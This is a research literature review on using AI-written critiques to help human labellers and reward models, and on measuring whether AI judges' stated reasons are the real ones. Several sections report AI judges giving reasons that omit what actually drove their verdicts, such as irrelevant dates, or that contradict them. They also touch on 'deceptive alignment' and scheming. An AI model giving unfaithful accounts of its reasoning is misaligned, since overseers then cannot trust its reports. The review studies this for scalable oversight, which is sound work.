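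Few studies measure how long people take to give reasons. Just and colleagues call human rationales costly and use a language model instead, but they don't measure the cost. Peng and colleagues timed their participants and found that people who answered a separate question about every feature took significantly longer than those who only made comparisons. People who answered those questions and also described the important features in words did not take significantly longer than the comparison-only group (p = 0.41). This result is encouraging but odd, because they had strictly more to do than the people who only answered the feature questions. With 12 people in each group, differences between individuals could easily hide a real increase in time. Participants were also reading scores off a given function, which is much quicker than explaining why one essay is better than another.

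None of these studies compares the time or money needed to write a critique of a language model's response with that needed to give a bare label, so they don't test whether critiques save either. Counting labels doesn't settle the question, because a learner also needs enough explanations. *Learning with Explanation Constraints* (2023) analyses how many explained examples a learner needs to satisfy the explanations on new data, separately from how many labels it needs. A NeurIPS reviewer of *Learning from discriminative feature feedback* (2018) worried that the method seems to shift the entire effort of building the model onto the user.

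## Critiques read before judging, by labellers and by reward models

A language model can write a critique in seconds, faster than a person can write reasons. A human labeller can then read it before choosing between two responses, or a reward model can read it before scoring them. In the pasta example, a labeller who knows nothing about altitude might pick the short, confident Response B. A critique that points out the wrong boiling point could prevent this mistake, but the same labeller couldn't tell if a critique wrongly accused Response A of an error.

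### Finding faults with a model's help

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, tested whether a model's critiques help labellers find faults in summaries. Each summary covered one aspect of a text, such as the tension in a short story. The team fine-tuned a language model to write and criticise these summaries. Labellers then listed as many faults in a summary as they could find, either without help or after seeing eight critiques from the model. The summaries came from the model, from people doing the task honestly, and from people who deliberately planted a flaw that was hard to spot.

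Labellers who saw the critiques listed about 50% more faults. They criticised 78% of the model's summaries, compared with 54% without critiques, and their average rating fell from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7. This could mean that they accepted whatever the model suggested, since they edited only 15.3% of the suggestions they used. The planted flaws provide a better test, because the people who wrote the flawed summaries knew what was wrong with them. Labellers found the planted flaw 45% of the time with critiques and 27% of the time without them.

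The people who wrote the misleading summaries also checked the faults that labellers listed, and considered 71% of those listed with assistance valid, compared with 73% of those listed without it. Assistance raised the number of valid faults per summary from 0.62 to 0.96, which implies that invalid ones also rose, from about 0.23 to 0.39. Reading the critiques took almost no extra time. In an earlier version of the experiment, labellers spent 6.3 minutes per summary with or without eight critiques, and listed 1.31 faults with them and 0.74 without.

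Two years later, in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained CriticGPT, a model that critiques computer code. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and described each one, aiming for bugs that an existing critic would miss in at least one of three attempts. They then ranked several critiques of the altered code. A reward model learned from these rankings, and reinforcement learning trained the critic to score well on it. The ranking was easier because contractors knew where the bug was, and they agreed with each other more often than on unaltered code.

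CriticGPT caught many more inserted bugs than human reviewers, who had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each critique. This comparison favours CriticGPT because it was trained mostly on inserted bugs. Contractors still preferred its critique to a human one in 63% of comparisons on bugs that ChatGPT produced and a labeller had already noticed.

CriticGPT also invented bugs and raised trivial objections much more often than people did. In one example, it correctly flagged an insecure check on file locations, but also warned that opening the file in read-only mode could create vulnerabilities. Critiques that contractors wrote by editing CriticGPT's had fewer false alarms than CriticGPT's own, but more than critiques people wrote alone. These teams of contractors and CriticGPT were more thorough than people working alone but no more thorough than CriticGPT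 alone, and the contractors contributed mainly by removing bad comments.

McAleese and colleagues also ran a version of CriticGPT on ChatGPT training data that a first annotator had rated "flawless", most of which was not code. Where the critic reported a problem, a second person reviewed the response with the critique at hand, and in 24% of these cases found that the problem substantially lowered the rating. Second reviewers without critiques gave similarly poor ratings to only 6% of "flawless" responses. This comparison doesn't separate the useful effect of the critic picking out suspicious responses from the effect of reviewers reading an argument against each response before judging it. The study didn't check the new ratings independently, so we can't tell how many reviewers the critiques misled.

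### Help with choosing between two responses

A longer list of faults does not necessarily lead to a better pairwise label. If the critic finds two more minor faults in each response, the labeller knows more about both but may still make the same choice. Both OpenAI teams also tested pairwise choices directly, and the results were disappointing.

Saunders and colleagues measured how well a single labeller matched the combined judgement of five unassisted labellers. Human-written critiques produced a statistically significant improvement. Model-written critiques made comparisons faster, but the gain in accuracy was indistinguishable from noise. The team dropped the design because detecting an effect required too much labelling.

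McAleese and colleagues used competition programming problems, whose test suites show which solutions work. Contractors saw one passing and one failing solution, with a critique of each, and had 20 minutes to choose between them without running the code. The critiques did not significantly help them choose correctly. The researchers suspect their critic was too weak for these solutions. They had sampled many solutions to find one that passed, but sampled only one critique of each, and they used an early version of the critic. A stronger critic might well do better, but these experiments give little support to the idea that model-written critiques make pairwise labels more accurate.

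Neither team trained a policy on the assisted labels. McAleese and colleagues call this the ideal test but considered it too expensive. They also warn that critics may remove some human biases but introduce new, consistent ones. Such errors don't average out across labels. Labellers working unaided make partly different mistakes, but those who read critiques from the same model may all repeat its mistakes.

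### When the critique is persuasive and wrong

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) describes how a rater who receives the answer along with a persuasive explanation may always defer to the assistant, which would defeat the purpose of having a human rater.

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) studied which kinds of help cause such deference. The task was to judge whether individual sentences from Gemini's responses were accurate, and the dataset had 1,918 sentences with reference labels. An AI rater searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict with a confidence level. It was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 80.6% for the majority vote of human raters. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, people were right 71.3% of the time and the AI only 60.5%. Sending just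 those sentences to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

The researchers then tested ten versions of the assistant that showed human raters different parts of the AI's output. Showing explanations, verdicts and confidence levels together made raters rely on the assistant too much. Showing only search results and quotations helped when the AI was right, did no harm when it was wrong, and brought overall accuracy to 91.3%. As raters gained practice, though, even this evidence stopped helping, and the versions that pushed them towards a verdict made them less accurate.

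The result suggests that a critique for labellers should quote the doubtful passage and leave the verdict to them, although judging one sentence is a narrower task than comparing two long responses. The human critiques in HelpSteer3 would suit labellers poorly because each must open with a rating.

Another possible remedy is to show people arguments for both answers. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) gave 192 people two-choice questions outside their expertise and let them consult GPT-4, which was right on 75% of the questions. Half the participants first read GPT-4's arguments for both answers. Their accuracy was no better overall, but it improved on the questions GPT-4 got wrong. In a second experiment, people checked GPT-4's long answers by researching online, with or without guidance from the model. Both groups became more confident in its answers, including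 the wrong ones. Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an earlier, more optimistic study and concluded that part of its success came from people who already knew facts the model didn't. That advantage is likely to shrink as models improve.

In the position paper *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four people rated a submission to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, after reading the same AI-written critique. They gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6, whereas the original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. One submission can't establish an effect, but this example illustrates how a shared critique could make labellers agree more without making them more accurate. Agreement between labellers, a standard check on data quality, would then be a misleading sign of quality.

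The effect may also depend on labellers' attitudes to AI. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), annotators checked tables of emissions data that an AI had filled in. Those with favourable views of AI left more of its errors uncorrected. More sceptical annotators changed more entries that were already right, but were still more accurate overall. This comparison covers fewer than half of the annotators, because the rest skipped the survey on attitudes.

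*Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025) reports a more encouraging result. The Qwen2.5-7B model correctly answered 46.1% of mathematics questions from the Chinese university entrance exam. People who assessed its answers reached 53.1% accuracy, and people who assessed critiques of those answers reached 56.3%. People therefore achieved most of the improvement over the model, 7.0 of 10.2 percentage points, without reading critiques.

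### Critiques as input to a reward model

A reward model can also read critiques. Ye, Greenlee-Scott and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Reward Models with Synthetic Critiques*, tested this at Cohere with a simple procedure:

1. A language model, the critic, reads the prompt and one response and writes a short paragraph on how helpful and correct the response is. It criticises the two responses in a pair separately and never learns which one the annotator preferred.
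2. The researchers append each critique to the response it describes.
3. The reward model reads the prompt, the response and the critique, and outputs a single score.
4. Training raises the score of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, as usual.
5. At test time, the same critic writes a critique of every new response before the reward model scores it.

The training loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\big(r(x,\, y_+\!:\!c_+) - r(x,\, y_-\!:\!c_-) - m\big)\right]$$

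where y₊ is the preferred response, y₋ the rejected one, and c₊ and c₋ are their critiques. The margin m is larger when the annotator recorded a stronger preference. If the scores differ by 0.8, a margin of 0.5 increases the penalty from 0.37 to 0.55, so training pushes the scores further apart. The baseline uses the same loss without the critiques. Nothing in the loss rewards the model for using a critique well, or penalises it for trusting a false one. It learns only whatever use of the text helps predict the label.

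The training set had 5,000 pairs from conversations with a chatbot. One annotator labelled each pair, and in 86.6% of pairs the preferred response was rated only "slightly better". Ye and colleagues combined six critics with three starting models: a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, a 35-billion-parameter base model from Cohere, and Command R, which Cohere had built by training that base model further, partly on preference data.

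They tested the reward models on RewardBench, which has 2,985 pairs of responses. A model is correct on a pair if it gives the better response the higher score, so guessing would score 50%. The table shows the average across RewardBench's four categories (ordinary chat, trick questions, safety and reasoning), weighted by the number of pairs in each.

| Critic | Llama 2 7B base | Cohere 35B base | Command R 35B |
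|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.2% | 62.9% | 77.8% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 44.6% | 63.9% | 66.8% |
| Command R | 55.8% | 66.9% | 74.0% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 59.7% | 63.4% | 70.5% |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 58.9% | 66.9% | 72.0% |
| Command R+ | 61.4% | 69.0% | 66.2% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 65.1% | 74.7% | 77.2% |

GPT-4 Turbo's critiques raised the accuracy of each of the two base models by about 12 points. Ye and colleagues report gains of 16 and 14 points, using their own weighted average of the categories. The weakest critic's critiques lowered the small Llama model's accuracy by almost nine points overall, and from 60.0% to 38.8% on safety questions. Evidently, poor critiques can make a reward model less accurate when it has learned to rely on critiques.

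When the reward model started from Command R, critiques from every critic lowered its pooled score, though GPT-4 Turbo's effect was too small to matter. On PandaLM, a separate test with labels from three people per pair, critiques lowered the Command R model's accuracy from 63.4% to between 51% and 55%. Critiques did help on the trick questions, where the worse response looks attractive. GPT-4 Turbo's critiques raised accuracy there from 73.9% to 82.5%, and those from three of the other critics also raised it. Ye and colleagues suggest that Command R's earlier preference training left critiques less room to help, which would explain a lack of improvement but not a decline. The decline may have occurred because 5,000 pairs were enough for the model to become dependent on the critiques but not enough for it to learn when it would be more accurate without them.

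In the ordinary chat category, the reward models built on the two base models picked the right response only 20% and 25% of the time without critiques, far below chance. They had apparently learned a pattern from the 5,000 training pairs that favoured the wrong response on this test. With more training data, accuracy in this category rose to 91%. Some of the benefit of critiques in the small-data experiments may therefore have arisen only because this training set was unusually misleading at that size.

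### Where the figure of 40 pairs comes from

Ye and colleagues estimate that one high-quality critique is worth roughly 40 ordinary preference pairs. They don't show the calculation, but the estimate matches their scaling experiment, which compared reward models trained on 5,000 pairs with critiques to models trained on 5,000, 50,000, 100,000 and 200,000 pairs without them. The model trained with GPT-4 Turbo's critiques scored higher on RewardBench than the one trained on 200,000 plain pairs, which is 40 times as many pairs.

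Each pair has two critiques, one for each response, so the same division gives 20 plain pairs per critique. The paper's conclusion states the claim more carefully, comparing one critique-enhanced pair with 40 plain pairs. The ratio also depends heavily on the critic. With critiques from Command R+, 5,000 pairs matched about 90,000 plain ones, a ratio of 18. With critiques from Command R or the larger Llama model, they matched about 62,000, a ratio of 12.

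These ratios are averages at one small training size, so they don't show how much the next critique would add. The researchers also generated Command R+ critiques for the larger training sets, and at 200,000 pairs the reward models with and without them performed about equally well. The ratios also leave out the critiques needed after training. Training a policy with such a reward model would mean running the critic on every response the policy produced, possibly millions of them, whereas a plain reward model, once trained, can score responses without a critic.

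The 40-pair figure concerns machine-written critiques that also accompany the responses at test time, so it can't show whether human-written reasons are worth the annotators' time. Ye and colleagues mention an early trial in which a small number of human critiques worked slightly better than GPT-4 Turbo's, but they give no numbers.

### How much comes from the critic's own knowledge

A reward model that reads GPT-4 Turbo's critiques is given GPT-4 Turbo's assessment of every response. If the critique of Response B says the boiling point is wrong, the reward model only needs to recognise the complaint. Any gain in accuracy could therefore come almost entirely from the critic, with the reward model converting critiques into scores.

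Ye and colleagues tried to rule this out by asking Command R+ to score the test responses itself, from 0 to 10. It was much less accurate than the reward models that read its critiques, with accuracies of 27.7% on trick questions and 6.7% on reasoning. But many of the reasoning failures were ties, which the researchers counted as errors, so the 6.7% reflects a scale that was too coarse rather than a preference for wrong answers. When Command R+ wrote a critique before scoring, its scores spread out and its accuracy on reasoning rose to 36.9%. Asking it to choose directly between the two responses would have been a fairer test of its ability to judge them.

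Most of the benefit on RewardBench seems to come from the critic knowing more than the model that reads its critiques. The clearest evidence is the cases in the table where the critic was no stronger than the reader. Command R's critiques lowered the accuracy of the reward model built on Command R by almost four points, and the small Llama chat model's critiques also hurt the reward model built on its own base version. The only comparable gain was one point, for the 35-billion-parameter base model reading the small Llama's critiques, which is little more than chance variation in a test of this size. Command R's critiques did, however, help Command R slightly on trick questions.

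Ye and colleagues always provided critiques from the same critic in both training and testing. They did not train with critiques and test without them, which would show whether the reward model had learned to judge better by itself. They also did not train a policy against any of the reward models, so it is unknown whether the higher accuracy would have produced better responses.

### Reward models that write their own critiques

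A reward model that writes its own critiques does not need an outside critic after training. Ankner, Paul and colleagues (2024) introduced one such design in *Critique-out-Loud Reward Models*. A much larger Llama model first writes critiques of the training responses, and the reward model learns to imitate them. The reward model then writes new critiques of the same responses. These replace the larger model's critiques for the rest of training, because the reward model will have only its own critiques when it is used, and they may be weaker or worded differently. Finally, the reward model learns to predict a score from the prompt, the response and its own critique, using the Bradley–Terry loss, while still being trained to write critiques.

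Training reward models to write a critique before scoring raised accuracy on RewardBench, compared with scalar reward models, by 4.65 percentage points for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and 5.84 for the 70-billion-parameter version. The stronger model that wrote the training critiques isn't used at test time, so these gains can't come from its judgments of the test responses. But the scalar baseline wasn't trained on those critiques, so the gains could come partly from the extra training data and partly from reasoning in writing before scoring.

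Critic-RM does without the larger teacher model. In *Self-Generated Critiques Boost Reward Modeling for Language Models*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2024) had a model write several candidate critiques with scores for each training response, and kept only the critiques whose scores agreed with the human preference. They then trained the model to write critiques and predict rewards together, shifting the emphasis from critiques to rewards during training. They report accuracy gains of 3.7% to 7.3% over standard reward models and language models used as judges. Because the filter relies only on the existing pairwise labels, it needs no extra human work, but it also can't catch a critique that prefers the right response for a false reason.

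*Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents DeepSeek-GRM, a reward model that writes its scores as text instead of predicting them with a separate layer. For each prompt and its responses, the model writes a set of principles, applies them in a critique, and gives each response a score from 1 to 10. It first trains on examples it generated itself, excluding those with wrong verdicts and prompts it always got right. Reinforcement learning with GRPO then rewards it for ranking the responses correctly.

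Generating new principles each time also lets the model use more computation for a harder judgement. Liu and colleagues sample up to 32 sets of principles and critiques and add up the scores. One sample can give only ten different scores, so ties are common, but the sum of 32 samples can take nearly 300 values. Different samples may also consider different aspects of the response. A second reward model can filter out samples that look unreliable before the scores are added.

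Averaged over four benchmarks, the 27-billion-parameter model scored 69.9 with a single sample, against 68.6 for a scalar model of the same size trained for comparison. With 32 samples and the filter, it scored 72.8. Most of the advantage therefore came from repeated sampling, which takes at least 32 times as much computation per judgement. The scalar model was still better at picking correct answers to questions with checkable solutions.

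The reward model in *RM-R1* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) first classifies a prompt as chat or reasoning. For chat, it writes a weighted rubric and compares the two responses against it. For reasoning prompts, such as mathematics or code, it solves the problem itself and then checks the responses against its solution. It could treat the pasta question as chat and write a criterion about altitude, or treat it as reasoning and work out the effect of altitude before looking for it in the responses.

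RM-R1 is first trained to imitate reasoning written by stronger models, then trained with reinforcement learning. Chen and colleagues report that it outperformed much larger models, including a 70-billion-parameter scalar reward model, by up to 4.9% on average across three benchmarks. The models differ in their starting points and training data, so this comparison doesn't show how much writing a rubric helps. When Wang and colleagues compared models with the same starting point, the conventional reward model did better, so the written text alone may not explain RM-R1's advantage.

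In the reinforcement-learning stage, both DeepSeek-GRM and RM-R1 receive an outcome reward, and correct verdicts turn out to rest on poor critiques quite often.

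## Whether a reward model's stated reasons are the right ones

Accuracy on a preference benchmark measures how often a reward model picks the response that people preferred, but not whether its critique was good. A critique can fail by giving reasons that people would reject, or reasons that they would accept but that did not influence the verdict.

### Three properties of a judgement

A verdict is correct if it matches the pairwise label. A critique agrees with human reasons to the degree that its reasons match those a person gave for the same preference. It is causally faithful if its stated reasons produced the verdict. In *Breaking the Chain*, Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026) describe faithfulness as the degree to which stated reasoning causes a prediction rather than merely accompanying it.

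Each property can hold without the other two. In the pasta example, the annotator preferred Response A because it takes the altitude into account. The first three invented judgements in this table each have exactly one of the properties.

| Verdict | Stated reason | What produced the verdict | Correct | Agrees with the human reason | Causally faithful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A has a better layout. | A is longer. | Yes | No | No |
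| B | A takes the altitude into account and B does not. | B came second. | No | Yes | No |
| B | B is shorter. | B is shorter. | No | No | Yes |
| A | A takes the altitude into account and B does not. | A is longer. | Yes | Yes | No |

*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a case like the second row, even though that row looks contrived. A reward model that was rewarded only for matching human reasons began to give verdicts inconsistent with the reasons it had just written.

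The judgement in the last row is the most worrying because it would pass any test that checks verdicts against labels and critiques against human reasons. A policy trained against such a model would learn to write longer answers, and the critiques would not reveal this.

### Why a correct verdict is weak evidence

Sun, Bai and colleagues (2026) point out in *Judging the Justification* that an outcome reward can't distinguish between two reward models that pick the preferred response equally often, however much their critiques differ.

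With two possible verdicts, a guess is right half the time. Suppose a reward model writes a sound critique for 60% of pairs, always judges those pairs correctly, and guesses on the rest. It will be right on 80% of pairs, and a quarter of its correct verdicts will lack a sound critique. If each question had 100 equally likely answers, guessing would add only 0.4 percentage points to the 60%, and fewer than 1% of the correct answers would be lucky guesses.

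Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) make this argument in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* and contrast preference judgements with mathematics. On the mathematics problems in MATH-500, the models they tested almost never reached a right answer through invalid reasoning. Developers who train models on mathematics often remove multiple-choice questions or make them open-ended to prevent such cases, but a pairwise comparison can't be made open-ended.

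### Comparing critiques with human reasons

Wang, Wang and colleagues measured how often models reach correct verdicts with flawed critiques on the validation set of HelpSteer3. They used a simple rule to check each verdict against the label, and Gemini 2.5 Pro to calculate how similar the model's critique was to the human ones. Critiques were flawed for 26.1% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct verdicts, 33.6% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's and 44.2% of those from a 7-billion-parameter version of RM-R1. Wrong verdicts almost always had flawed critiques too.

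"Flawed" covers critiques that are false and critiques that are true but miss the main point. In one example, a user asks what caused the French Revolution. One response blames mainly the king's weakness, which the human critic called inaccurate. The reward model described both responses as factually correct and chose the better one for its structure.

Part of the contrast with mathematics may come from how the researchers measured it. Gemini could accept a solution that used a different method from the reference if each step was valid. A critique that gives a good reason the human didn't mention is less similar to the human critique, so it may count as flawed.

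Wang, Liu and colleagues used a finer measure, which they call rationale consistency. They sampled 250 HelpSteer3 examples from each of its four domains, and GPT-5 split each human rationale into separate reasons, discarding generic remarks. The researchers kept examples with three to seven reasons. The model under test then lists its own five most important reasons before giving its verdict, and another language model scores how well each one matches each human reason, from 0 to 1. Each reason can count towards only one match, so "B follows the instructions better" can't earn credit for three separate instructions. The measure is

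$$\text{RC} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\frac{S_k}{H_k}$$

where N is the number of examples, H_k is the number of human reasons in example k, and S_k is the highest total score that any one-to-one matching achieves.

One example concerns a request for advertisements for a product called Tips, with the theme of playing a game in advance to relieve stress and a "count limit" of 100. The human preferred Response B and gave four points:

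1. Response A never names the product.
2. Response A uses hashtags, which don't suit an advertisement.
3. Response A exceeds 100 characters.
4. Response B leaves out the idea of playing in advance.

OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini both chose B. o3-mini's stated reasons were B's emoji, its label for each option, and its heading, which promises fewer than 100 characters but doesn't show that the advertisements are that short. None of these reasons is on the human list, so o3-mini scored 0 out of 4. o3's explanation covered the missing name, the broken character limit and B's omission of playing in advance, and scored 3 out of 4.

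Wang, Liu and colleagues tested 19 models released over the previous year, and the best reached only about 0.4. Across the whole test, o3 and o3-mini were about equally accurate, but o3-mini's rationale consistency was almost 50% lower. Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash showed a similar gap.

Wang, Liu and colleagues call a right verdict with wrong reasons "deceptive alignment". The term usually describes a model that has its own goals and behaves well in training to protect them. They cite two works on that possibility, Hubinger and colleagues' *Risks from Learned Optimization* and Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs*. Nothing in o3-mini's remarks about emoji suggests hidden goals or an intention to mislead.

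*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses a more neutral term, "spurious correctness", for the share of correct verdicts whose critiques fail a check against a reference. Gemini 3 Pro produced the references. For HelpSteer3, it merged the annotators' comments into one explanation, and for two datasets without comments, it wrote an explanation for the known label. The same model then checked each critique by extracting the decisive points from the reference, looking for them in the critique, and passing or failing the critique as a whole.

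The table shows a selection of the HelpSteer3 results.

| Model | Correct verdicts | Spurious correctness |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 78.1% | 5.6% |
| GPT-5 (thinking) | 76.0% | 11.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.4% | 12.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (thinking) | 79.9% | 12.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (thinking) | 77.5% | 29.5% |
| RM-R1-Qwen-32B | 75.1% | 32.9% |
| Qwen3-14B | 74.1% | 40.0% |
| RRM-32B | 74.7% | 59.0% |

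Accuracy varies by less than six points, while spurious correctness varies tenfold. Lai and colleagues conclude that models that reason at length before answering give fewer spurious verdicts. This holds for GPT-5, Claude and a small Qwen model, but DeepSeek-V3.2 did worse with thinking than without it on all three datasets.

RRM-32B, a specialised reward model, gave a correct verdict with an acceptable critique on 30.6% of pairs. Its overall accuracy was 74.7%, compared with the about 65% it would have reached by guessing on all the other pairs, so luck can't fully explain its other correct verdicts. RRM-32B may rely on cues that often accompany quality, such as neat formatting, or some of its critiques may be sound but differ from the reference.

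Lai and colleagues also used RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B as reward models to train the same 8-billion-parameter policy. The measured reward rose steadily in both runs. The policy's average score on tests of general ability, science, coding and instruction-following kept improving with Qwen3-14B but collapsed with RRM-32B. Benchmark accuracy couldn't have predicted this, since the two reward models were almost equally accurate. Lai and colleagues attribute the collapse to spurious correctness. That is plausible, but the reward models differ in size and training as well as in the quality of their critiques, and comparing two models can't separate these causes.

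### How far to trust these measurements

A preference can have several good reasons, and no annotator lists them all. Suppose eight valid reasons favour one response and a human names four. A flawless judge who lists five of the eight at random would match 2.5 of the human's four on average, giving a rationale consistency of about 0.6. The best models' score of 0.4 is therefore less bad than a comparison with a perfect score of 1 suggests. The fairest comparison would be with the score that one careful annotator gets against another. Rationale consistency is also lenient in one respect, because it counts only how many human reasons the model recovers. A model that finds three of four human reasons and invents two faults scores the same as one that finds the same three and adds two valid points.

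The reasons humans give can also depend on how they interpret the request. The advertisement request sets a "count limit 100" without specifying the unit. If the user meant words, Response A is within the limit, and the third point on the human list is wrong. A judge who read the request that way would lose credit for it.

*Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026) uses a language model to check, without a reference, whether the critique of a correctly judged pair names any specific, substantive difference in favour of the chosen response. A critique passes if it identifies a factual error in the rejected response, even one that no human mentioned, but not if it cites only conciseness or formatting.

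Sun and colleagues break the critique into individual claims. They check whether the text supports each claim, whether the claims cover the important differences between the responses, and whether the verdict follows from them. For the last check, they calculate the minimum support for the verdict that is consistent with the critique. Suppose accuracy has a weight of 0.7 and clarity 0.3, and each comparison runs from −1 (B is far better) to 1 (A is far better). If the critique establishes that A leads by at least 0.5 on accuracy but doesn't mention clarity, B could still be far better on clarity, so the minimum support for A is 0.7 × 0.5 − 0.3 × 1 = 0.05. This is above zero, so the critique justifies choosing A. If the critique established a lead of 0.4 on accuracy, the minimum would be −0.02, and the critique would not justify that choice.

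These checks accept any good reason, but they rely on language models to recognise one without human help. Wang, Wang and colleagues tested this ability on 49 HelpSteer3 critiques that they had marked as correct or flawed. When the models assessed the critiques directly, Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with the marks 73% of the time, GPT-5 mini 49%, and GPT-4o mini 27%, which is far below the 50% expected from random guessing. Gemini's agreement rose to between 80% and 94%, depending on the similarity measure, when it compared each critique with the human one. Checking one small claim at a time, as Sun and colleagues do, may be easier than assessing a whole critique, but these results are a reason to be cautious about dropping the human reference.

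The recommended method, which compares only the core points, was 92% accurate with Gemini. That was measured on only 49 examples, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 81% to 97%. If the matcher misjudged 8% of critiques in each direction, Gemini 2.5 Pro's measured 26.1% would mean a true rate of about 22%. Errors of this size would change the figure, but the problem would remain. Errors may also favour some models, for instance those that phrase their reasons like the human annotators.

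Wang, Liu and colleagues replaced their matching model, Qwen3 Plus, with the stronger DeepSeek-R1 and got nearly identical scores. They also asked other annotators to write separate reasons for creative-writing pairs and kept the 207 pairs on which the annotators agreed. The models' ranking stayed similar, with a correlation of 0.85. The measure is therefore stable, although the two matching models could share the same mistakes.

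The R-Align figures have a more obvious weakness. Gemini 3 Pro wrote the references, judged the critiques, and came out best on all three datasets. On PPE-Preference, one of the datasets without human comments, its accuracy of 62.7% was among the lowest of the large general models, yet only 1.6% of its correct verdicts counted as spurious. A model is likely to rate reasoning like its own highly. Lai and colleagues checked its judgements against those of human annotators, but it still had the advantage of having written the references.

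Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate of flawed critiques on HelpSteer3 is 12.4% by R-Align's method and 26.1% by Wang, Wang and colleagues' method. R-Align merges several annotators' comments, which gives a critique more ways to pass and may explain part of the difference. Comparisons between models within one study are more informative than any single rate.

Even if a reward model's reasons matched the annotators' stated reasons perfectly, those might not be why the annotators chose as they did, because people may come up with reasons only after choosing. HelpSteer3 reduces this risk by having annotators write about each response before they state a preference, but it can't rule it out. For the datasets without comments, Gemini wrote the R-Align references after the choices were made and took no part in them. A reward model that matched these references perfectly would have learned to explain the labels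 as Gemini does.

### Changing something to see whether the verdict changes

To show that a stated reason produced a verdict, researchers need an intervention rather than any of these measurements. They change one thing, hold the rest fixed, and see whether the verdict changes.

In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) tested whether irrelevant dates affected models' choices and whether the models' stated reasons mentioned them. Six models judged 100 pairs of factual explanations and 100 pairs of creative writing. One response in each pair was labelled as dating from 1950 and the other from 2025, and then the dates were swapped. On the factual explanations, the swap produced a 30-percentage-point change in how often GPT-4o chose the first response, but its reasons never mentioned the dates. On the creative writing, the change for Claude 3 Haiku was 71 points,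 and its reasons never mentioned the dates either. Qwen3-235B mentioned the dates in 57% of its reasons for the factual explanations but only 5% for the creative writing, although they influenced its choices about equally in both.

These judges left out a cause of their verdicts, so their reasons were at best incomplete. However, the required format put the choice before the reason, so if a judge followed that order, its reason couldn't have affected its choice. Reward models that write the critique first may behave differently.

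One remedy also has the judge write its reasons first. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, labelled summaries as the work of a language model or an older system, sometimes falsely, and found that the labels affected both verdicts and explanations. Their remedy requires the judge to write notes with quotations on each criterion, then score from those notes alone, without changing them. This made judgements much less sensitive to the labels. It doesn't prove that the explanations are faithful, since a judge that always prefers the longer summary and always praises its accuracy would also be unaffected by labels.

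Another way to test an explanation of a reward model, used in *RewardExplainer* (2026), is to add the named feature to the lower-scoring response, remove it from the higher-scoring one, and score both again. For the pasta pair, this would mean deleting the altitude from Response A while keeping its length and warmth. If the reward model still scored A higher by the same margin, the altitude probably did not decide the verdict. As with the swaps that Peng and colleagues proposed, it is difficult to edit one feature of a text without changing others.

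Researchers can test whether a written critique matters by removing it. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) had judges give verdicts with and without first writing an explanation. Without one, judgements on clear-cut comparisons generally became less consistent. On hard comparisons, weaker models often became much less consistent, while a few of the strongest stayed stable or improved slightly. Writing an explanation therefore affects many verdicts, but this may be only because it gives the model more computation before it decides, whatever the text contains.

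Editing the critique is a more precise test, and Somov and colleagues come closest to it. They chose tasks in which a fixed rule turns written intermediate steps into an answer. In the task most like judging responses, a model grades a student's chemistry answer by marking six to eight weighted statements as true or false and then giving a total. They changed some of the marks, returned the edited list to the model, and asked for the total again. A faithful model should give the total that follows from the edited marks.

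The study tested 12 models on four tasks. On the chemistry task, the models' scores followed from their own lists 63% of the time on average, but fit both the original and the edited list only 46% of the time. In fact-checking, the figures were 72% and 49%. A model can therefore look consistent with its list even though it reached the answer some other way. The largest model, Qwen3-235B, had the widest gap when predicting the output of code (74% and 16%), probably because it could work out the answer from the code and ignore the edited steps.

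Models followed an edit that spoiled a correct list more often than one that repaired a faulty list. This suggests that correcting a judge's critique is an unreliable way to correct the judge. But a judge can be right to ignore an edit. If an edited critique falsely said that Response B gives the right boiling point, a good judge would reread B and reject the change. The models in these experiments still had the original material, so some may have trusted it over the edited text.

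Somov and colleagues tested graders and fact-checkers, not pairwise reward models. A direct equivalent for reward models would be to edit a model's critique just before the verdict and let the model continue. Ye and colleagues provide indirect evidence. They found that poor critiques from an outside model made some reward models much less accurate, so those reward models clearly used the critiques, although they hadn't written them.

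Looking inside the model doesn't yet settle whether its stated reasons are the right ones either. The probability of the final verdict word reveals little because the model's earlier text has usually already committed it to a verdict, as *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) points out. *Opening LLM Judges* (2026) reports that researchers could read preferences from judges' internal activity and change verdicts by altering that activity, but it doesn't claim that the judges used those same signals to reach their own verdicts.

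Most of the inconsistency disappeared when Somov and colleagues had the model pass its list to a tool that calculated the answer. The tool ensures that the verdict follows from the list, but the model still decides what to put on the list. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) tested that step with medical conversations from HealthBench. The researchers kept one criterion fixed and reversed the response. The judge's verdict on the criterion should also have reversed, but it did so in only 37.7% of 493 pairs.

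## Training reward models on human critiques as well as labels

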